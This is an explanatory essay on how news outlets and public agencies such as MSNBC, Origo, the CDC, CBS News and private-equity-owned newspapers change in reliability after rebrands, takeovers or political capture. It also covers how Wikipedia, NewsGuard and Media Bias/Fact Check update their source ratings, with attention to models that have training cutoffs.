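In November 2025 the American cable news channel MSNBC became MS NOW. Its owner, Comcast, was moving most of its cable channels into a new company, Versant, and NBC kept its name and logo. The channel kept its well-known presenters and its liberal leaning. It had announced the new name three months in advance.

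Training text that ends before August 2025 doesn't include MSNBC's new name, MS NOW. A model trained on it would probably treat MS NOW as an obscure website and trust it too little. Even a model with a June 2026 cutoff has less than a year of text about MS NOW, compared with almost thirty years about MSNBC.

By the rough rule for successors, k should be close to 1 for the channel's talk programmes. It should be somewhat lower for news reports, because the channel gave up its access to NBC News's correspondents and hired its own reporters. The channel also inherits MSNBC's whole record, including the faults.

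### Political capture in Hungary

Origo was one of Hungary's most popular news sites and belonged to the country's largest telephone company. In June 2014 its editor in chief, Gergő Sáling, lost his job shortly after the site reported on expensive foreign trips by János Lázár, one of the prime minister's closest aides. The company denied any political motive, but many of the journalists resigned. The telephone company sold the site less than two years later. By the end of 2018 Origo belonged to a foundation that controlled more than 400 outlets friendly to Viktor Orbán's government, and its own coverage had become reliably pro-government.

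Origo's staff understood what was happening in 2014, and their resignations were public. Someone who judged the site only by its articles would have taken longer to notice, because a captured site has no reason to falsify football results or the weather. A model trained on text from before 2014 would be right to trust much of what Origo published in 2018, but not its attacks on opposition politicians.

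In June 2020, journalists at Index, another leading site, changed their public gauge of their own independence from "independent" to "in danger". A businessman with ties to the government had recently bought half of the company that sold the site's advertising. In July the head of Index's board dismissed the editor in chief, Szabolcs Dull, and more than 70 journalists resigned. Many of them launched a new site, Telex, that October. A model whose training data ended in mid-2020 would rate Index as trustworthy but have no information about Telex, where most of the people who had earned Index that reputation now worked.

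### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

For decades, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was a standard reference for doctors far beyond the United States. Its page on vaccines and autism used to report that researchers had found no connection between autism and anything that vaccines contain. The CDC changed the page on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). According to the new text, it "is not an evidence-based claim" to say that vaccines don't cause autism, because research has "not ruled out" that the ones given to infants do. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that scientific reviews of vaccines disappeared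 from the website.

The CDC's scientists had no part in changing its web page on autism and vaccines. CDC officials told CBS News (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*) that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, wrote the change and told an employee in the acting director's office to make it. Earlier changes to the page had gone through specialists at two of the agency's centres. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had personally ordered the new wording.

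The department defended it as a matter of transparency. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said that studies had "not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that health agencies had dismissed research suggesting ways vaccines might cause autism.

The idea that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism goes back to a 1998 study that proved fraudulent and that the journal retracted. The evidence against a link is very strong. According to Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, independent researchers in seven countries have since found no link in more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people.

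Nixon's defence relies on the fact that no study can show that an effect is exactly zero, which Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation accepts. But each large study that finds no effect lowers the limit on how big a hidden one could be, and "not ruled out" is just as true of any other harmless thing. Pezzulo (2026) points out in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* that science also can't rule out that the writer rode Godzilla to a supermarket during the Trojan War.

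Doctors and reporters who knew the old page recognised the change within a day. Pezzulo treated the wording as new in a July 2026 post, eight months after it went up. The page was also confusing. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk, because of an agreement between Kennedy's side and Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose support had helped Kennedy win confirmation. A search tool could have passed on either the old message or its opposite, depending on whether it returned only the heading or only the opening sentence.

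In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of recommended childhood immunisations from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. The administration argued that the United States should follow other successful countries, particularly Denmark. Critics replied that Denmark has free health care for everyone and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against.

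Unlike the autism page, a vaccine schedule is a recommendation, and countries with good scientists recommend different things. The CDC's schedule had been trustworthy because the agency arrived at it through a standing committee of outside experts. In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed every member and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics. The January change apparently bypassed even the new committee.

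The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, and in March 2026 a federal court suspended the changes, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports. The case concerned whether the department had followed the law on how agencies make decisions, so the order is not a scientific finding about the schedule. The government appealed, and by June, according to Techdirt, President Trump was trying to bring in the Danish model by executive order. In late September, Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026) found that decisions on vaccine recommendations had stopped.

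Before these events, an assistant could use the same CDC page to answer both what the CDC recommends and which vaccines a child should have. The CDC is still the authority on its own recommendations, though they have changed from month to month. When a parent asks which vaccines a child should have, an assistant now needs other sources as well.

Doctors have moved from the CDC to other sources. John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts who had relied on the CDC for 30 years, now calls it "a completely unreputable source of information" (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*). Some paediatricians have started writing their own material for families. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes vaccine recommendations, and Maureen Durkin, a professor of population health at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told The Transmitter that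 health insurers increasingly follow such advice.

Durkin disagreed with Snyder about the agency as a whole. She thought most of the CDC's information on autism was accurate and helpful, apart from the vaccine update. The day after the rewrite, CBS News had found other health agency pages on autism and vaccines unchanged. Other researchers were warier. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the agency's public information could no longer be trusted, even though qualified scientists still worked there. Eric Fombonne, an emeritus professor at Oregon Health & Science University, would accept new CDC findings only if the agency set its analysis plan in advance and released all the data.

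Durkin's view seems the better guide to pages that the agency's own experts wrote and nobody has since changed. Fombonne's conditions suit new claims on subjects that Kennedy has campaigned about. But Durkin was speaking in November 2025, and the pages she found accurate may have changed since, so an assistant would have to compare the current text with an older copy.

A model trained before the change learned both that the CDC is reliable and that vaccines don't cause autism, and the two now conflict. Its training data included so much about vaccines and autism that it may not defer to the CDC on that question. But when the CDC publishes something about a new vaccine, the model may have only the agency's name to go on. A model that learned to distrust the whole agency would make the opposite mistake, and might ignore a correct warning about a measles outbreak.

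### CBS News, where people disagree about the decline

In 2025 David Ellison, a film producer and son of the billionaire Larry Ellison, took over Paramount, the parent company of CBS News. Paramount had recently paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump, as CJR's *60 Minutes of Soft Soap* (2025) notes. In October Ellison made Bari Weiss, founder of the news and opinion site The Free Press, editor in chief of CBS News. She had never worked in television news. Fortune (2025) described some people as expecting Weiss to bring balance to a liberal profession and others as seeing her as a conservative posing as a centrist.

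Management argues that many news organisations have lost the trust of people who aren't liberal, and that a more balanced approach could win them back. The columnist Ross Douthat described this as Weiss's formal goal in an interview that The Daily Beast covered. If that is right, some of what critics call interference is an editor correcting an old slant.

The critics' first example is a *60 Minutes* report on Venezuelan men whom the United States had deported to a prison in El Salvador. CBS withdrew it on 21 December 2025, three hours before the programme was due to start. Weiss said it wasn't ready and needed more from the administration. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, replied that the network's lawyers and standards department had cleared it, and called the decision political. CBS broadcast the report the following month. Quillette's *A Story Spiked* (2026) found that the cancellation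 raised troubling questions about editorial independence. This criticism carries more weight than the same complaint from the left because the magazine shares many of Weiss's views.

In May 2026 Weiss dismissed Alfonsi, a second correspondent, the executive producer and three other senior staff. CJR's *The Outgoing Greats of 60 Minutes* (2026) names all six. Scott Pelley, another correspondent, lost his job soon afterwards and said he had been told to "inject falsehoods and bias into a politically sensitive story". Walsh acknowledges in *Fire Bari Weiss!* (2026) that media critics asked Pelley to be more specific. According to Defector, he then told the New York Times that he meant Weiss's interventions in one of his reports. CBS also closed its radio news service that May, after 98 years.

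Pelley's charge is the most serious because it concerns false statements rather than emphasis. He had first-hand knowledge, but also reason to be angry. In October 2026, *60 Minutes* broadcast Lesley Stahl's report on violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank, but only after a "contentious" edit with Weiss, according to Raw Story's *CBS star weighed quitting as ‘heated’ Bari Weiss clash upended ‘60 Minutes’* (2026). An argument over a report that still aired could be a sign of political pressure or of ordinary editing.

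Falling audiences don't show whether a programme has become less accurate, because viewers can leave an accurate programme or stay with an inaccurate one. Vaillancourt (2026) reports in *MAGA-Curious CBS Boss Cornered on ’60 Minutes’ Catastrophe* that 5.64 million people watched *60 Minutes* on 25 October, its lowest figure of the season. A football game beforehand usually raises the number, but CBS had none that day. Weiss said that she wasn't working for popularity.

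The old CBS may not have been as good as its reputation either. Balko (2026), a fierce critic of Weiss, argues in *Scott Pelley Shows How Legacy Media Got It Wrong* that the network's habit of giving both sides equal treatment was doing damage before she arrived.

A count of false statements before and after October 2025 would settle the dispute, but neither side offers one. Nobody disputes that CBS News lost experienced staff, and that loss justifies somewhat less trust, mainly on subjects the Trump administration cares about. But six weeks after Weiss's appointment, CBS News put the words "false claim" in its headline about the CDC's autism page. An assistant that had stopped trusting the network by then would have dismissed a good report on one of those subjects.

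A model trained before the takeover would give *60 Minutes* the trust the program had built up over half a century. A model trained on text from 2026 would have a large number of hostile articles in its training data, many of which repeat the same few accounts. Raw Story's piece, for example, relays a report by the media newsletter Status, so the two count as one source.

The same question may soon apply to CNN, because Paramount has moved to acquire its owner, Warner Bros. Discovery. When asked in October whether she wanted to run CNN too, Weiss said that CBS News was a big enough challenge.

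### A decline that never happened

The blog post *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* repeated a story from a site called The Editorial. A conservative publisher in Alabama had supposedly bought 47 small weekly papers and replaced most of their journalists with AI. In the story, subscribers left, printers refused the work, and every paper closed. The story also included a retired teacher in Grove Hill who printed a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers.

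A reader then alerted the blogger, who knows local news well and sits on the board of an organisation that funds it, to problems with the post. Some of the newspapers on the list still seemed to exist. The Editorial appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and its reporter may not have been a real person. The blogger put an apology at the top of the post and left the rest in place, including a headline that ends "They all died."

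The story was easy to believe because it resembled real events. CNET did publish error-filled AI articles, and someone did fill the Ashland Daily Tidings with rewritten copy. The details about the teacher made the story more convincing. Such details used to be weak evidence that a reporter had gone to the town, but a language model can now produce them easily. The better test was to check whether two or three of the 47 papers had published that week, since even one that had would have disproved the claim that all had closed.

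A model may have trained on the post, on a copy made before the apology, or on pages that repeated the story. It could then distrust newspapers that still report accurately, and blame a publisher for closing them. An assistant should therefore require the same corroboration for a report that a newspaper has collapsed as for any other serious accusation.

### How common such changes are

Reporters find some kinds of change much more easily than others.

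| Change | Who brought it to light | Time until the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen bylines at TUAW | A former writer and a technology site | Within the month |
| AI articles at CNET | Another technology site | About two months |
| The fake Ashland Daily Tidings | The state's public broadcaster | Nearly two years |
| The CDC's autism page | Doctors and health reporters | A day |
| Pressure on Index | Its own journalists | A month before the editor's dismissal |

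In each of these cases, someone with an audience had a reason to investigate. When a trade magazine's editors retire one by one, there is no famous former writer to draw attention to the decline. Improvements are even easier to miss, because a paper that hires a fact-checker gets little coverage for it. CNET is the only possible recovery among these cases, and there is little evidence for it.

Reported cases are a poor guide to how often trusted sources get worse. Suppose 1,000 newspapers change hands and 100 of them get much worse. Reporters cover 50 of those 100, and nine of the 900 that stayed as good as before. Someone who learned about newspaper sales from these articles would see 50 declines in 59 sales, or 85%, when the true rate is 10%. A language model learns about sales from much the same kind of articles.

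A better estimate for revived domains would be fairly easy to get. At least 2,500 American newspapers closed between 2005 and 2022, according to a New York Times count that Twin Cities Business cites. A researcher could pick 200 of them at random and look up who holds each one's web address now. For takeovers, a researcher could choose a list of newspapers before anyone knows which will decline, then take the same measurements for those that are sold and those that aren't.

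## Statistical studies of what changes after a takeover

Economists and political scientists have studied what changes after a takeover, using data from hundreds of newspapers and television stations. They counted the subjects that outlets covered and the journalists they employed, and some also looked at political slant. None checked whether the published statements were true, so an assistant can use the results only as indirect evidence of reliability.

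### The Wall Street Journal under Rupert Murdoch

In August 2007 the media owner Rupert Murdoch bought the Wall Street Journal from the Bancroft family, which had controlled it since 1902. *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) measured how much of the paper's front page was about politics each weekday in 2007 and 2008, and did the same for the New York Times, which kept its owner.

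| Share of front-page stories about politics | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall Street Journal | 29.9% | 47.1% | +17.3 points |
| New York Times | 59.8% | 66.6% | +6.8 points |

Some of the Journal's increase would have happened anyway, because 2008 was an election year. The Times covered the same election, so its 6.8-point increase is used to estimate that part. The remaining 10.5 points are the estimated effect of the sale. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that both papers would have changed by the same amount without the sale.

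That assumption looks doubtful for elections. Archer and Clinton also coded three months of 2004, another election year. The Journal's share was then almost nine points higher than in early 2007, while the Times's was about the same. An election therefore seems to change the Journal's front page more than the Times's. But when the researchers left out every story about candidates and campaigns, the estimate was still 11 points, and comparisons with USA Today and the Washington Post gave 18 and 19 points.

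The financial crisis is harder to rule out as an explanation. In autumn 2008 the bank rescues made government policy the biggest business story in the country, so a business newspaper would have put more politics on its front page under any owner.

Archer and Clinton did not examine how the Journal covered politics, and more political stories are no reason to trust a paper less. Other subjects lost space, including health and medicine, which took up 6% of the Journal's front-page coverage in 2007 but 2% in three of the next four years, according to the Pew Research Center. An assistant should therefore expect fewer health stories from the Journal, but the drop is not evidence that their quality fell.

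### Newspapers bought by investment firms

Private equity funds buy companies with investors' money and try to raise their value quickly. *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (Ewens, Gupta and Howell, 2022) covers 1,610 American daily newspapers from 2001 to 2019. Private equity funds owned 262 of them at some point. After a purchase, the share of articles containing terms such as "city council" or "zoning" fell by 3.6 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level. The share about national politics rose by 1.3 percentage points. The papers published about 17% fewer articles in total.

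LinkedIn profiles suggest that the number of reporters fell by 7.3% and the number of editors by 8.9%, though the figure for reporters is statistically weaker. Peterson and Dunaway (2023), in *The New News Barons*, used media directories for 211 major newspapers from 2005 to 2022 and found a larger cut. Papers bought by private equity or hedge funds lost nine reporters and editors, or 14% of the average newsroom, compared with papers under other owners.

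Staff cuts alone don't prove that the remaining journalists had less time to check each article or took less care with it. In Ewens and colleagues' figures, the number of articles fell by a larger percentage than the number of reporters, which works out at about 10% fewer articles per reporter. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different subsets of newspapers.

Buyers also don't choose newspapers at random. Private equity funds tended to buy papers with low circulation, which may already have been in decline. To test for this, Ewens and colleagues pretended that each purchase had happened five years earlier. They found no significant change in content or staffing after the false date, but circulation was already falling.

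The economists want to know what the new owner caused, but an assistant only needs to know whether a newspaper is less reliable after a sale, whatever the reason. If owners tend to sell papers that are already failing, a sale is a warning sign even when the buyer does no harm. Difference-in-differences removes any gap between sold and unsold papers that existed before the sale, so its estimates may understate how much an assistant should learn from the fact that a paper was sold.

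Some of the results favour the buyers. Newspapers owned by private equity firms were less likely to close, and Ewens and colleagues' figures imply that about 11 of the 262 would have shut without the buyouts. Ewens and colleagues also cite Turkel and colleagues, who found that financial investors had little effect on investigative journalism.

The kind of buyer seems to matter more than the sale itself. Newspapers that moved to independent ownership had about 10% more reporters than they would have had under private equity, and devoted a larger share of their articles to local government. Newspapers that moved to family ownership also published more about local government and had more editors.

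### Television chains that went in opposite directions

Even buyers of the same kind can have opposite effects. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) studied the three largest owners of American television stations, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray. The researchers counted how often each local newscast named a local place, using transcripts from 723 stations between 2013 and 2019. Their strictest comparison was between stations in the same media market, which had the same local events to report.

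| Buyer | Local places named per newscast (average about 15) | Advertising time | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinclair | Down by about 1.5 | Up 6.3% | No detectable change |
| Nexstar | Up by 1.0 to 1.4 | Up 3.9% | Small increase |
| Gray | No clear change | No clear change | No change |

Mentions of local politicians moved in the same directions, by 30% to 40% of their usual level. Earlier research, which Martin and colleagues review, had focused mostly on Sinclair. It found that after Sinclair bought one group of stations, they covered national politics more and local politics less, and framed the news more conservatively. Applying those results to every chain would have led to wrong conclusions about Nexstar.

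Nexstar's increase doesn't prove that its journalism improved, because a list of car crashes also contains place names. Free Press (2025), an advocacy group critical of broadcasting mergers, called Nexstar "the worse offender" in comments on a planned change to the industry's rules.

 It cited a study for this, and argued that conglomerates in general favour national content over local journalism.

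After Sinclair's takeovers, mentions of local place names fell by an average of about 10% over the whole period, but the drop had reached 18% by the third year. This favors reducing trust in a source gradually after a sale over cutting it all at once on the day.

### What a captured paper leaves out

Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, found that the Hungarian government gave large amounts of advertising to politically connected media, which in return heavily favoured the government in their coverage of corruption. They used sudden shifts in advertising and coverage around changes of ownership and other events to rule out ordinary commercial explanations.

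One of those events was a public break between politicians and the investor who controlled the favoured media. In an earlier version of the paper, Szeidl and Szucs report that the connected newspaper covered corruption less than the opposition newspaper before the break, but not after it. The favours ended because a relationship broke down, so a list of newspaper sales would not show the change. This is also one of the few measured examples of coverage recovering.

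A captured newspaper can leave out a corruption scandal without printing anything false, so the absence of coverage is very weak evidence that there was no scandal. An assistant therefore needs to judge separately how far to believe what the paper prints and how much to infer from what it leaves out.

### Detecting a change from the coverage alone

Ownership can be hard to trace. Ewens and colleagues think they almost certainly undercounted private equity's newspapers, because the funds own them through layers of holding companies. Researchers can also look for sudden changes in what an outlet covers.

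*A Dynamic Embedding Model of the Media Landscape* (Rappaz, Bourgeois and Aberer, 2019) models the coverage of 7,278 news sources from February 2015 to May 2018, using GDELT, a public database of which sources covered which events. For each month, the model represents every source and every event as a list of 20 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how likely the source is to cover the event. Training adjusts the numbers until events that a source covered score higher than randomly chosen events that it didn't.

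Suppose the model used two numbers instead of 20 and placed a newspaper at (3, 1), a local court case at (1, 0) and a White House story at (0, 1). The newspaper's score would be 3 for the court case and 1 for the White House story. If a new owner switched the newspaper to national news, training would move the newspaper towards (1, 3). The real model's 20 numbers have no such simple meanings, but sources that choose the same events still end up close together.

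The model starts each month from the sources' positions in the previous month and penalises large moves, so a source moves far only if its choice of events has changed a lot. The model also predicted coverage better than a version that treated each month separately, ranking a covered event above an uncovered one 93% of the time rather than 90%.

Rappaz and colleagues then searched for takeovers in two steps. First they found the sources that had moved closest to others over the whole period, and mapped the points where they gathered. Several of these points were large chains, including Sinclair, Gray and the newspaper group GateHouse. This step measures only the overall change in distance between two sources, from the first month to the last, so it can't tell a slow drift from a sudden jump. The second step can, because it ranks sources by their largest single-month move towards one of those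 points.

Stations that Sinclair bought from Bonten Media Group in September 2017 showed some of the largest changes. Shortly after the sale, their content became much more like that of Sinclair's other stations. Several GateHouse outlets also became more alike around April 2017, without any matching purchase. The researchers suggest that GateHouse may have been aligning its content, a change that would not appear in ownership records.

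The model doesn't use the content of articles, so a newspaper could start printing falsehoods about the same events and keep its position. The fake Ashland Daily Tidings would have resembled a healthy local paper because it copied stories from one. The researchers also dropped every source that was inactive in any month, about 93% of the total, which excludes new outlets and most revived domains. The method detects sources that converge on a group, so it could miss a paper that declines on its own.

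Rappaz and colleagues don't report how many takeovers produced no detectable change, or how many sudden moves had harmless causes. A sudden move is therefore a good reason to check a source's recent claims, but not to trust the source less before anyone has checked them.

### How much a sale should lower trust

Measuring accuracy directly would take a lot of checking, but it is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% accuracy with difference-in-differences, researchers would need about 730 checked claims from each of four groups (sold and unsold papers, before and after the sale), or roughly 2,900 in all. The result would be more useful to an assistant than another count of topics.

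Until someone measures the change in accuracy directly, the staffing studies allow a rough guess. Suppose 15% of the claims in reporters' drafts are wrong and editing brings this down to 5%. If a newsroom loses 14% of its staff and catches 14% fewer errors, the published error rate rises to 6.4%. On these assumptions, the average purchase by an investment firm lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, although a few papers could have become much worse.

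The two-state model allows for such papers. Its 20% chance that a newspaper declines in the year of its sale is an assumption, and these studies can't replace it with a measured figure. They do support using different figures for different buyers. Two years after the training cutoff, confidence in a new claim is 0.92 if the buyer is a family that keeps the newsroom (a 5% chance of decline) and 0.86 if it is a firm known for deep cuts (30%), compared with 0.92 for a paper that kept its owner.

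A sale by itself should therefore lower an assistant's confidence in a paper's claims by zero to about six percentage points, depending on the buyer. For the Harwick Courier, which an unknown holding company bought, the original 20% is a reasonable default. The dismissal of most of its reporters is much stronger evidence than the sale, since the average investment owner cuts only about one journalist in seven.

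## How human raters keep their judgments current

Wikipedia's volunteer editors face much the same problem as an AI assistant. They have to decide which newspapers to accept as evidence, and the articles they cite come from many different years. Since 2018 they have collected their decisions in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a list of the sources they argue about most often. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate thousands more sites with point systems.

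### Wikipedia's list

Anyone can edit the list, but an entry must summarise past discussions among editors, mostly on a public noticeboard. A source qualifies after two significant discussions or one formal consultation, called a request for comment. A discussion can count as significant with only two participants. After a request for comment, an editor weighs the arguments and writes up the outcome, which normally stands until a newer consultation overturns it.

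| Rating | What it means for editors |
| --- | --- |
| Generally reliable | They can usually cite the source within its area of expertise |
| No consensus, or marginally reliable | They decide case by case |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about a living person |
| Deprecated | They should almost never cite it, and the software may warn them if they try |
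| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, usually because of spam |

A source that isn't on the list may be excellent, terrible or just obscure.

Many entries apply only to certain subjects or parts of a site. Editors treat the New York Post as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They trust articles by Forbes staff but not most articles by outside contributors. The web address no longer distinguishes the two, so a reader has to check the byline. According to the perennial sources list, editors should not treat a detail as untrue just because China Daily, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, left it out.

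Other entries have dates. The rating of Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, applies from 12 March 2014, the day of a mass staff dismissal. Editors consider Human Events, an American conservative publication, generally unreliable from May 2019, when a former editor of Breitbart News took over. HuffPost's entry records an improvement, with a warning about articles from before 2012.

These date-specific ratings follow the perennial sources list's general rule that when a source changes, the new verdict doesn't apply to what it published before the change. If editors haven't discussed a source for four calendar years, the list marks the discussions as stale, but editors should assume the old rating still holds unless they have reason to think something has changed. The two-state model supports this assumption, since four years without news lowers confidence in a good paper's claims only from 0.94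 to 0.89.

### How long a new rating takes

| Source | What changed | New rating | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNET | AI-written articles from November 2022 | February 2023 | 3 months |
| Human Events | New editor in chief in May 2019 | 2019 | Under 8 months |
| CNET | Sale to Red Ventures in 2020 | 2023 or later | Over 2 years |
| Fox News on politics | Decline that editors date from November 2020 | 2023 | 2 to 3 years |
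| Lenta.ru | Dismissal of staff in March 2014 | 2019 | About 5 years |
| Newsweek | Sale to IBT Media in 2013 | 2018 or later | About 5 years or more |
| HuffPost | Improvement from 2012 | 2020 | About 8 years |

The last three delays are long partly because the list didn't exist until 2018, but editors also act faster on some changes than on others. They downgraded CNET a month after Futurism exposed its AI articles, because reporters had already found the errors and the date they began. Editors had no such evidence of the milder decline after the sale until 2023, when The Verge reported on pressure from advertisers. They then rated CNET "no consensus" for October 2020 to October 2022, between its reliable and unreliable periods.

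Wikipedia's editors have been slower to reconsider CNET since its sale to Ziff Davis in August 2024. In June 2025 their perennial sources list included a note that the reasons for considering CNET unreliable "may no longer apply", but the rating had not changed.

The Washington Post Company sold Newsweek in 2010, the magazine merged with the owner of The Daily Beast, and IBT Media bought it in 2013, according to Nieman Lab. Wikipedia's editors rate it marginally reliable after 2013. Media Bias Fact Check's *Newsweek* gives the magazine an overall rating of "Mostly Factual", from which a reader can't tell how far to trust an issue from 1995.

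Fox News shows why editors take so long to agree on a source that changes gradually. In 2010 Wikipedia editors judged it biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they could no longer agree on its coverage of politics and science. They debated it again two years later, in a discussion archived as *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*. One editor cited press reports that Fox had laid off more than a dozen digital reporters and some of its research and fact-checking staff around the 2020 election. Others saw no significant change in the news coverage since the previous vote, and pointed out that many of the alleged errors were in headlines, which editors already don't accept as evidence. Some wanted a downgrade because they thought volunteers shouldn't have to separate good Fox articles from bad ones.

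The debate lasted almost eight weeks and left Fox marginally reliable. The administrator who closed it warned that the community has "limited capacity" for such discussions. Another consultation in 2023 lowered the rating to generally unreliable for politics coverage from November 2020 onwards. Editors left science coverage and earlier politics coverage as marginally reliable. News reports mentioned the lower rating in June 2024, when it was already on the list.

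Anyone who looked up Fox's political coverage in 2021 therefore found a rating that editors later decided was too high for that year. Some sources never get a new rating. Gawker, a gossip site that closed in 2016, returned under another company in 2021 and closed again in 2023. Editors never discussed the second version.

### NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none.

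| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
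| Names its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

On NewsGuard's scale, a site with 60 points or more "generally maintains basic standards", in some cases with significant exceptions. NewsGuard asks a site for comment before failing it on any criterion, and senior editors and both chief executives review every rating. NewsGuard updates ratings "periodically", with no fixed interval, and publishes each site's rating history.

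None of the criteria measures how many reporters a site has, so the Harwick Courier wouldn't lose a point for dismissing most of its reporters. If its articles became so bad that the Courier failed the first two criteria, it would still have 60 points, the minimum for "Credible with Exceptions". It would probably also fail on corrections, which would lower its score to 47.5. But an assistant that sees only a score of 60 can't tell whether a site fails the first two criteria, or passes them but neglects corrections, mixes news with opinion, hides its owners and doesn't label its advertising.

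A site that improves can recover fairly quickly. It can pass the first criterion if it hasn't published serious falsehoods in recent months and no longer features the old ones prominently.

Media Bias Fact Check's *Methodology* (2026) scores factual reporting from 0 to 10, where 0 is best. Failed fact checks make up 40% of the score, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness 10%. The reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full articles, and considers fact checks from the past five years. Errors the outlet has corrected don't count. Like NewsGuard, Media Bias Fact Check has no fixed interval between reviews.

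The five-year limit can delay an outlet's recovery. Eight uncorrected errors from a previous owner's time add 3.2 points to the score (8 × 0.4) until the errors are five years old, although a new editor could remove those points by publishing corrections. The method also does not adjust for how much an outlet publishes. Ten failed checks give the worst possible mark in that category whether the outlet published 500 articles or 50,000, while a small paper that nobody checks can get a perfect mark.

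The company also gives a separate credibility rating, with points for accuracy, political neutrality, traffic and age. A neutral site with heavy traffic that has existed for ten years gets six points before accuracy is counted, which is enough for "High Credibility". The company automatically gives its lowest credibility rating to sites it classes as questionable, which can include those that publish AI-generated articles without human oversight. This should catch the worst cases, but a declining newspaper still gets points for its age and traffic, whatever has happened to its newsroom.

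### Agreement between raters, and how often scores change

Lin and colleagues tested whether experts agree by comparing six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After estimating the missing scores, the researchers found that one underlying measure of quality could account for 68% of the variation.

The raters agreed more on the order of sites than on the scores themselves. With all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, one group of professional fact-checkers put 80% of the sites it rated below 0.60, while Ad Fontes Media put 29% of its sites below that level. Part of this gap arises because the two groups chose different sites, but they also disagreed about individual ones. For example, Ad Fontes gave the Chicago Tribune 0.90 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.58.

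Raters can also change their minds when the source hasn't changed. Wikipedia's editors banned most uses of the Daily Mail in 2017, though some objected that it was reliable on certain subjects or had been better in the past. NewsGuard also rated the paper's website poorly at first. After a senior Daily Mail executive objected, NewsGuard reviewed the site again and concluded, as quoted by Nieman Lab, "We made a mistake and have changed the rating."

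Agreement between raters doesn't prove that their ratings are current, because they might all be relying on the same old reputation. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how the NewsGuard database changes. NewsGuard has added and reassessed sources since 2019, and in an early summary, Lühring and colleagues describe the ratings as stable over time.

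Stable ratings could mean that few sites changed, or that NewsGuard was slow to notice when they did. An overall measure can't distinguish between the two. It could also stay almost the same while a few newspapers collapsed, just as an ordinary calibration test would miss the Courier. To find out how quickly NewsGuard reacts, a researcher would need to know when each of a set of newspapers changed and when NewsGuard next rated it.

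### Today's score on yesterday's article

Researchers often measure misinformation by counting links to sites that score below 60. If they use current scores to judge old links, their results can be badly wrong.

Nieman Lab (2018) reported that Fox News failed three of NewsGuard's nine criteria: corrections, ownership, and who was in charge. With the current weights, that gives 75 points. By September 2022, Fox had 57, according to scores published by Lin and colleagues. If 10% of the links people shared in 2018 went to Fox and 5% went to other sites below 60, a researcher who used 60 as the cutoff and relied on the 2018 scores would call 5% of the links untrustworthy. With the 2022 scores, the figure would be 15%, even if every other site's score stayed the same.

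The links' average score would fall by only 1.8 points (10% of 18). This is why Jana Lasser, who co-wrote the NewsGuard study, recommends the full score over a two-way label in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. The full score reduces the error, but the researcher would still be judging 2018 articles by a 2022 rating.

It is better to use ratings from the same period as the articles. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, used a September 2024 copy of NewsGuard's database, which overlapped with the study period. Changes in a database's coverage can also distort comparisons over time. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022), NewsGuard's database covered between 20% and 60% of the links that members of the US Congress posted, and the share rose steadily.

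A rating made when an article appeared isn't always the best one for judging it. Wikipedia's 2023 verdict on Fox's political coverage in 2021 draws on evidence that editors didn't have in 2021. An assistant should therefore look for the latest judgment about the period in which the article appeared. To do so, it needs to know when each rating was made and which period the rating describes. NewsGuard's rating history shows when its ratings were made. Wikipedia has dated entries that specify the period, but only for a minority of sources.

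### Disputes over who rates

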